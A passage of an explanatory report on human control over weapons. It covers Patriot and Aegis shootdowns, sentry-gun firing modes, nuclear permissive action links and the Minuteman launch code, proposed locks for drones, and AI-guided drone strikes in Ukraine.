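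The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view. Engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for crews to handle step by step, so operators switched Patriot to automatic. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then cut training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect.

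Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 the Army was telling crews that automatic engagement was the default. Engineers had upgraded Patriot several times by then, but the system had had an automatic mode from the beginning. The Army had previously prohibited that mode, and made it the default by changing its instructions.

### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, as it began its descent. A symbol on the screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an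 identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained, were watching up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. That success probably made them more inclined to believe the next warning.

The British board found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, though the known Iraqi threat would have justified much narrower ones. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery couldn't send a second, unencrypted type of IFF query because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States,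 so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that it fired automatically.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board, the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But a crew has a strong reason not to wait if it believes a missile is about to hit its radar.

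It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary doesn't name one, but it describes a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile, which fits the semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in that mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Hawley, however, traces both of that year's losses to the Army's reliance on automatic operation. The accounts may be compatible if the battery used automatic engagement only for ballistic missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss, though working safeguards elsewhere might have prevented it. If the crew did fire the missile, the automation that mattered was the computer's incorrect label on the screen, which a person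 accepted at the approval step.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, a makeshift interlock that prevented any launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April, while this interlock was in force, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

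In Hawley's reconstruction, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18.

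The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A person therefore took the step that released the missile without realising that it was the approval step. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was relying on hindsight when it judged that the evidence had been sufficient at the time.

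### What the investigators wanted changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board put at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With around 60 batteries operating, there may have been millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

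The board found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the air-defence systems shared too little information. It also thought the way Patriot was operated did not suit the conditions. A largely automatic protocol and operators trained to trust the software would suit heavy missile attacks, but this war had few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator oversight and control of major system actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, an example of what Boulanin and colleagues call control of the environment.

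After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this is often impractical against ballistic missiles because there is too little time to ask. No more missiles came, so the war didn't test how much the new rule weakened missile defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The Army also now trains crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the changes too small and reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. For years, air-defence systems had been required to have "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

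He regards such errors as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in sufficiently complex systems. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that includes Iran Air 655 among its cases, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. An earlier Patriot failure was avoidable. The computer's tracking had become less precise because the system had been running for so long without a restart. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for that long.

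Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. Patriot's history partly supports this. Its developers gave it broad classification criteria and no intermediate steps, and no operator could correct these flaws within a minute. But the Army chose the default mode, the training and the rules of engagement, and could change all of them later.

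### The Army's way and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show how two services can run similar machines differently, with the Army relying more on the system and the Navy more on people. The Army's guidance for Patriot favoured the automatic mode, its training relied on rote drills, and the success of 1991 encouraged crews to trust what the system showed them. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning.

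The comparison is convincing evidence that you can't tell from a weapon's list of modes how much thinking its operators do. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends has in effect made a semi-automatic system automatic. The comparison is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer, because the two services had different missions and there were only a few accidents to compare. The manual also dates from three years after the worst accident involving Aegis, so it isn't evidence of what sailors learned before the accident. Even under the manual, crews are to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, and a similar assumption contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

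### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire. The main official source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

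The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. The airliner headed toward the ship and did not answer radio warnings. One operator detected a military IFF signal and reported the contact as an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment set to query the area around the airfield. Another sailor checked the civilian flight schedule and missed the airliner's flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes that mistake partly to the dark control room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

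Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. In roughly the last 30 seconds, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack. The aircraft was climbing, and Aegis had recorded its altitude correctly. The investigation never satisfactorily explained the error. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

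Aegis supplied accurate data, including the airliner's civilian IFF signal, but people had to interpret them. Crowe stated that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". Iranian military aircraft were known to send the civilian signal too, so it didn't establish that the aircraft was civilian. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether a contact was ascending or descending, a small design change that might have exposed the crew's mistake.

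Crowe defended the captain and placed the main responsibility on Iran. He doubted that the altitude report had determined the decision to fire, since an unidentified aircraft was approaching during a battle and would not respond. On his account, the crew might have fired even if they had read the screen correctly. If he was wrong, the people with authority to act did not absorb accurate information that was on board in time.

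It is hard to say whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner. Software that took the altitude directly from the radar would not have mistaken a climb for a dive. But a system set to engage every approaching aircraft that did not identify itself as friendly could still have fired, perhaps sooner.

### South Korea's sentry guns

Makers have also offered a choice of modes on sentry guns, which shoot at people rather than the missiles and aircraft that ships and Patriot batteries mostly target. Two South Korean models use cameras and heat sensors to watch a perimeter. One of them, Samsung's SGR-A1, completed in 2006, reportedly could only alert an operator, who took control, warned the person through a loudspeaker and decided whether to fire. Each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. It could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but like other sentry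 guns it could not distinguish a civilian from a soldier. It was out of service by 2017.

The Super aEgis II, which the South Korean company DODAAM completed in 2010, carries a 12.7-millimetre machine gun. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, it can detect and fire at people on its own out to three kilometres. DODAAM first designed it to carry out every step itself, including giving a spoken warning. SIPRI, citing a 2015 BBC report, writes that prospective buyers feared it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then revised it to offer three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command before it can shoot. In the second, an operator supervises the gun and can override it. In the third, the gun fires with no one watching in real time.

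DODAAM said that all its customers had chosen the first mode. The supplier's claim is plausible, since the buyers had asked for the safeguards and wanted more human control than DODAAM had planned. The reported buyers included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the guns to guard air bases and other sites where a mistaken shot could easily hit one of their own people.

Some lawyers argue that the third mode would always be unlawful because the gun cannot tell civilians from combatants or weigh the harm it might cause. Others think it could be lawful where civilians are unlikely to be present, such as in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. SIPRI reports that South Korea never fielded either gun there because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone, although IEEE Spectrum mentions reports of tests. An owner who accepted the second argument would not need to modify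 the Super aEgis II, because the third mode is already installed. The password controls who can fire the gun in the first mode but doesn't stop the owner from switching to another mode.

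## Physical and cryptographic locks on the use of weapons

Many nuclear weapons have much stronger locks than the password on a sentry gun, because governments wanted to stop even the soldiers guarding a weapon from using it without orders. The American locks are the best documented. Their designers follow the "always/never" rule, which says the weapon must always detonate when the president orders it and never otherwise.

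### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link is a coded device in or attached to a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, explains that the device prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. The soldiers who look after the weapon don't have the code. A higher authority holds it and releases it only to make the weapon ready for use.

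In later versions, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon. Tampering with the lock also disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Some weapons also have a command disablement system that lets a person ruin essential parts without an explosion. Others have a system that automatically destroys critical parts when it senses an intruder.

Even these locks are partly meant to delay unauthorised use. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order for the agency that designs and builds US warheads, defines use control as measures that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. The department keeps the required delays classified. It also tells researchers to pursue technology that would make unauthorised use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon.

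A thief would therefore need something close to a weapons factory, which the US government, as the weapon's owner, already has.

### A signal that a person must enter

US warheads also contain safety switches called stronglinks, which keep electrical energy away from the parts that start the explosion. Modern rules require two in each firing system. One lets energy through only after it receives a particular pattern of pulses that shows a person intends to use the weapon. A human must enter this pattern, and designers may not store it in the weapon. The other lets energy through when sensors detect the motion of a proper flight, so a missile warhead sitting on a truck won't arm. Until the weapon receives the enabling signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident must not exceed one in a million.

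Supporters of human approval want an autonomous weapon to have a physical part that keeps it safe until a person acts. The first switch comes close to this, but engineers designed it to protect against lightning, fire and stray current. Stopping a determined person requires a permissive action link.

The two-person rule is a procedure that requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule can fail if both people agree to break it or if one of them falls asleep. The Department of Energy prefers engineered measures for preventing accidents and wants procedures only where engineered measures won't work. It requires both engineered measures and procedures against deliberate misuse.

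### Why the United States began to lock its weapons

In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its allies. The Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles in Britain from 1958 to 1963 under dual-key control, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications*. Dual-key control requires both governments to take part in a launch.

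Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey saw aircraft on the runway with live nuclear weapons on board and allied pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a teenage sentry with a carbine. After a congressional committee reported on these arrangements, President John F. Kennedy halted the spread of the weapons among allies, and engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, rushed to develop coded locks. They first called them "prescribed action links", then changed "prescribed" to "permissive" so the locks would sound less restrictive to the military.

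Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962. In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) argues that the government wanted to keep control of weapons held by allies, and of weapons near the West German border that an invading army might capture or a desperate junior officer might fire. He argues that the locks had nothing to do with American launch officers going rogue.

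The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post on a cryptography mailing list, senior generals also resisted because they thought Kennedy too young and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. But the military also wanted to move weapons closer to the front, and the locks let it do so without losing control of them.

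The US was slow to install permissive action links. During an armed dispute between two NATO members in 1974, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still lacked them. Installation took two more years to complete.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns the code for Minuteman, a missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. Bellovin points out that this code controlled the launch of the missile and didn't lock the warhead, so it was not a permissive action link.

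Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missile's launch code at 00000000 until 1977. When the House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true, the military replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

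Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own technical manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight dials and instructs crews to keep them at zero under normal conditions. To launch, a crew member turned a switch on the panel, and the checklist had no step for entering another code. The 1978 edition was the first to tell crews to insert an unlock code.

Blair's argument is stronger. The strongest evidence is a declassified 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It records that the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. The crews therefore had the code with them. A random code kept in the centre would have been no better than eight zeros, because a lock can't enforce a higher authority's approval if the people it is meant to restrain can open it themselves.

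Speed was probably the main reason for this arrangement. Blair recalled in a National Park Service interview that a crew could fire within 60 seconds of receiving an order. Bellovin wasn't surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a launch.

In 1977, Strategic Air Command installed panels that required a code from outside. It had decided to let one crew member nap during a shift, so it needed a technical safeguard against the officer who stayed awake. The command allowed naps because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would then be on duty more often. According to Blair, crews had already long been napping on shift, in violation of the two-person rule.

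### Submarines and British bombs

US missile submarines had no such lock until 1997. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine captain, recounts in an article for the Naval Submarine League that the Navy argued a lock was redundant because a launch involved so many crew members. Submarines were also unlikely to be captured and hard to reach by radio.

In 1992 a federal commission led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended that the Navy lock a critical component of the launch system in a safe on board, which the crew could open only with information sent from outside. The Navy began using the system on October 1, 1997. It had insisted that the lock not delay a launch, make the missiles less reliable or lengthen the launch order, so crews open the safe during other preparations.

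Lyman writes that the commission dismissed the idea of a rogue crew. It accepted the lock because the Cold War had ended and because the contents of the safe would give the captain a second, independent proof that the order was genuine.

The commission also looked at devices that could destroy a nuclear missile after launch, similar to the means of terminating an attack in the Senate's draft. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, found little public information on what became of that idea. NTI notes that large parts of the commission's review are still classified.

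Britain relied on discipline for longer. In 2007 the BBC programme Newsnight reported in *British nukes were protected by bike locks* that neither the Royal Air Force nor the Royal Navy had installed permissive action links. The air force kept its nuclear bombs until 1998. A person could arm one with the type of key used for bicycle locks, without entering a code, according to a passage of the report quoted in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007). The Navy had resisted locks, arguing that it would be "invidious" to suggest its officers might defy clear orders.

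In 2007, British submarine commanders could still, in theory, launch nuclear weapons without a code from the prime minister, and the defence ministry defended its safeguards, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). No British crew is known to have attempted an unauthorised launch, but this is only weak evidence in the Navy's favour because such attempts would be extremely rare anyway.

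### Promises to keep a human in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment didn't require either country to change any equipment or admit inspectors, and a later leader could abandon it without modifying any weapons.

The commitment also covers the decision to release the codes, which a lock on a warhead doesn't control. A permissive action link checks whether a code is correct, and it would open even if a computer program had decided to send the code. A state could therefore automate that decision while keeping every lock, or leave it to humans without any locks, as the Royal Navy did.

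Some proposals would build part of the commitment to human control into the technical systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a binding agreement on human control and suggests technical talks about automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These firebreaks would operate in the command system, upstream of the locks on individual weapons. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that each nuclear-armed state can review its own safeguards without waiting for an agreement.

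NTI (2025) reports its science advisers' concern that a human in the loop might be necessary for nuclear security but insufficient as AI changes. A president who decides within minutes based on a false warning is still in control in the sense of the 2024 statement.

### What could lock a conventional weapon

Conventional weapons already use some of the same components. Many shells and missiles have fuzes that arm only after sensing a launch. This protects the crew from accidents, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a target. The table shows how four stronger mechanisms would affect the search drone, which looks for tanks on its own.

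| Mechanism | Closest existing example | Would the drone have to wait for approval of each tank? |
|---|---|---|
| An arming circuit that needs an operator's signal | The manual firing mode of the Super aEgis II | Yes, if no other mode can close the circuit |
| A signed authorisation for each engagement | Coded launch orders for nuclear missiles | Yes |
| Area and time limits in protected firmware | Flight limits on civilian drones | No |
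| Self-neutralisation | Mines that destroy or deactivate themselves | No |

No armed force appears to have announced an autonomous weapon that needs a signed authorisation for every engagement, though the cryptography it would require is standard. In such a system, a drone would send an officer a picture of a tank. If the officer approved the attack, a computer at headquarters would use a secret key to sign a message naming the drone, the tank and an expiry time. A chip in the drone would check the signature and close the arming circuit only if it was valid. An enemy without the key could not forge the message, and the crew could not reuse it after it expired.

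This design has two weak points. The drone's software would have to determine whether the tank in view is still the one in the message, and the chip can't verify that an officer looked at the picture. An army that gave the signing key to a tablet that approved every request automatically would repeat the mistake of setting the code to eight zeros.

Limits on area and time are easier to build because they need no radio link. Directive 3000.09 already requires both. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 revision added the limit on area and weakened the demand for proof. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon behaved as required, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence". The directive leaves engineers free to put the limits in software that the department can change.

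A manufacturer can easily remove limits enforced by its own firmware. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, used to block its drones from flying in restricted zones in the United States. In January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that pilots can dismiss, a change it could make with a firmware update.

Self-neutralisation has the longest record. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These requirements limit how long a forgotten mine stays dangerous, but an active mine still explodes without anyone's approval.

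*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent proposal. Planners would turn parts of a mission order into machine-checkable rules, such as limits on the area, period and types of target. An officer would approve the plan, and a chip in the vehicle would block any action outside it, with or without a radio link. If the vehicle lost contact, its authority would lapse at the limits set in the plan. If headquarters revoked the mission, the chip would stop the vehicle as soon as the message got through. The chip would also keep records, which could help inspectors.

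For selected kinds of attack, the plan could require approval from several officers, so that one compromised component could not authorise force alone. But each approval would come from software that applies an officer's rules. An armed force could set the software to refer a case to a commander or to approve it automatically. With automatic approval, the drone might receive three approvals to attack a tank that none of the three officers had seen. This design suits people who think judgment before launch is enough, and would give them a firmer guarantee than a written order does.

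Blycha and colleagues illustrate the system with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing of the whole system among the open questions.

An AI company that runs its model only on its own servers also has some control over the model's use, because it can switch it off.

### What a lock costs in a fight

The military objection to these locks is that a lock can fail or an enemy can jam the signal that opens it, and either could lead to defeat in a battle. An article in War on the Rocks makes the related argument that no command system can reconcile tight control over nuclear weapons with the flexibility that war requires.

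As supporters of locks can point out, nuclear forces accepted this risk for weapons thought essential to national survival, but they did so late and on their own terms. Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman code in the launch centres for 15 years, and the Navy waited until the Cold War was over, then insisted on a lock that caused no delay. The nuclear record shows that engineers can make a lock reliable enough if they have the time and money, but it is weaker evidence that armed forces will give up fighting power for control.

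The trade-off is also different for cheap weapons. The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile and can afford to guard and inspect each one. A small attack drone may cost a few hundred dollars, and an army can use thousands in a week. As an illustration, if a drone costs $500 and a good lock adds $50, a budget that would have bought 100,000 drones buys about 91,000. If the lock also wrongly blocks one attack in a hundred, about 900 more drones are wasted. Losses on that scale would matter to an army whose opponent uses unlocked drones.

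Jamming makes the problem worse. A nuclear launch order is one short message sent over networks built to survive an attack, but a drone that needs authorisation for each engagement has to receive it near the target, where the enemy is trying hardest to block it. An army could avoid this by loading the authorisation before launch, but the officer could then approve only an area and a type of target, unless someone had already found a specific target.

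Signing keys for drones are harder to protect than nuclear codes. A few headquarters can hold the codes for a nuclear arsenal, but an army that fires thousands of drones a week would probably have to distribute signing keys to hundreds of units. Many of the people who are supposed to need approval would then be close to the keys used to grant it.

The benefit of each lock is also smaller for drones than for nuclear weapons. One unauthorised nuclear detonation could kill hundreds of thousands of people, while a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill a few. The harm from drones can still add up, because a single software error can affect every drone that runs the same program. This strengthens the case for locks on large fleets, although each lock still costs as much.

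Armies have their own reason to lock cheap drones, since an enemy can recover and reuse one that fails to explode. A start-up code would make that harder, much as permissive action links protected nuclear weapons near the West German border. But the crew would enter the code only once, before launch, and the drone could then search for tanks without further human approval.

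## Drones that complete an attack without a radio link

An ordinary remotely piloted drone needs a pilot to complete an attack only because it carries no computer that could steer it. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers it by radio until it hits the target. If the signal stops, the drone usually drifts off course or crashes. The drone has no interlock, and nobody designed its dependence on a pilot as a safeguard. Russia and Ukraine have put growing effort into drones with computers that can steer them since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

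### How jamming removes the pilot

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Pilots tend to lose the video feed in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends and the target may carry its own jammer.

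An army can keep human approval despite jamming, but jamming makes this harder. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of fibre-optic drones, which trail a control cable that can't be jammed. It also links drones in mesh networks, so that they relay each other's signals. With either method, the pilot can still approve an attack or break it off. But a cable adds weight and can snag, and a mesh network still has to transmit by radio. A drone that finishes the attack with onboard software needs neither a cable nor a network, and without a control link it gives the enemy no signal to trace back to the operator.

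### Locking on to a target

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the TFL-1, a camera and small computer that fit onto another manufacturer's drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test outside Kyiv in which an employee drove a car along a dirt road as the target. The pilot flew the drone by hand, found the car on the video and selected it. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

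After the lock, the drone can complete its attack even if the radio link drops, because the software finds the target again in each new video frame and corrects the course. The Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking in a digital camera. The pilot has approved an attack on a particular vehicle but can't call it off once the link has failed. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Little can change in that time, although a civilian car could still pull up beside the target.

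The Fourth Law claims that the module works over the last 500 metres, costs from $150, adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone and multiplies hit rates by two to five. If the company is right, an army using the module spends 22 to 60 percent as much on drones per hit as it did before. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives a price under $100 and a range of 400 to 500 metres.

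All ten drones hit their targets in early trials, but only about half of one brigade's first 20 combat uses succeeded, according to UAS Vision. Twenty uses are too few to measure a hit rate precisely, and there is no figure for the same crews without the module. A 50 percent hit rate would fit the company's claim if unaided drones hit 10 to 25 percent of the time.

The hypothetical $50 lock described earlier would also add 10 percent to the price of a $500 drone, but it would not produce more hits. An army short of money has good reason to buy the guidance module without the lock. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

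### When nobody designates a target

The same drone can also fly without any pilot if its software can search for a target as well as follow one.

| Stage of the attack | With a designated target | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew prepares the drone | The crew also loads a route, images of the terrain and a type of target |
| On the way | The pilot steers by radio | The software compares the ground with the stored images |
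| Finding the target | The pilot spots it on the video | The software looks for a match |
| Last human act | Locking on, a few hundred metres away | Launching, often many kilometres away |
| If the software confuses two objects | The drone misses, or hits something near the target | The drone attacks something that no person chose |

Searching for a target is harder than tracking a marked car, because the software has to recognise a whole class of objects from any angle and in any light instead of finding the same shape in the next frame. But the TFL-1 already contains a neural network that recognises tanks and other vehicles. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the company's tools could let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly toward one by itself. A member of the test team said that humans select the targets.

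Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly has both functions. Ukrainian military intelligence described its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U can navigate by comparing its camera's view with images stored on board, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Operators can also fly it manually over a Ukrainian mobile network, UNITED24 Media reports. If these reports are correct, operators can choose whether to control the V2U themselves, as they can with the Super aEgis II sentry gun. Nearly all public information about the drone comes from Ukraine, which has taken captured ones apart but also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

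### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six Molniyas, small, cheap fixed-wing drones that Russia mass-produces, flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

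The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on August 24, based on accounts from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, who concluded that the drone had no pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation, lists their reasons. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group transmitted radio signals. Inside Molniyas that had attacked the city, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a consumer product for robotics and machine vision that sells from $249.

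The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drone, but they don't show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link, as older cruise missiles do. The computer's memory provides stronger evidence. It was unencrypted, so specialists could view the terrain images used for navigation and read code listing the kinds of object the software was meant to recognise and attack. They believe the operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, where the software would then choose a target, most likely the propane tanks.

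Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins. But the reporters took those photographs at the wreckage of two other drones that were largely intact, and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials are the only public source for what that drone's computer contained. Their account is plausible and consistent with the other drones, but no neutral party has confirmed it.

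How much the software decided is also debatable. A person had picked the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it, and the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. If the tank was the target, the software selected it and the weapon was autonomous. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie*.

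The deaths resulted from a failure to avoid a building, not from mistaking people for propane tanks. A pilot with a working link might have seen the wall in time or broken off the attack, although pilots also crash drones. An approval step would probably not have prevented the attack on the station, because the people who launched the drones had already decided to attack it.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an earlier entry in the OECD's incident database, states that V2Us had attacked groups of people, including at markets. The entry's summary is AI-generated and doesn't mention deaths, so it is weak evidence against Bondar's claim.

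The city has since adapted to this kind of weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the city's defences include about 240 miles of netting, and plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A human pilot watching the video would probably still recognise the tanks.

Ukrainian investigators have linked Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer modules to four families of Russian weapons. Nvidia doesn't sell the modules in Russia, but buyers can get them from resellers, and US export controls on data-centre chips don't cover them. The lack of an onboard computer is a technical constraint, but a weak one if the part costs $249 and fits in a small drone.

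### Ukraine's rule and its exceptions

Ukraine reportedly used autonomous drones against people in a 2024 trial near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, described the trial to New Scientist in 2026. According to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, ten quadcopters flew to a set area, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could recall them. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

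Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the trial as unconfirmed because no footage of the attacks has appeared and, on an active front, something else could have killed the soldiers. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* notes that attacking anything in an area risks killing friendly troops or civilians, and that it is unclear whether the quadcopters did better than human pilots would have.

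Kokhanovskyy's company did not repeat the trial. According to Channel 24, Ukrainian rules effectively bar AI from making the final decision to strike. The rules apply even to the interceptors that Kokhanovskyy now develops against Russian attack drones, which carry no people. An officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment said its pilots use automatic tracking and terminal guidance, but not drones that select their own targets.

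Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Either the rule allows exceptions for tests, or it is less strict than Channel 24 suggests. The defence ministry's wording is consistent with both. The ministry says that a human decides to use AI guidance, which is also true of a search drone, since a person decides to launch it.

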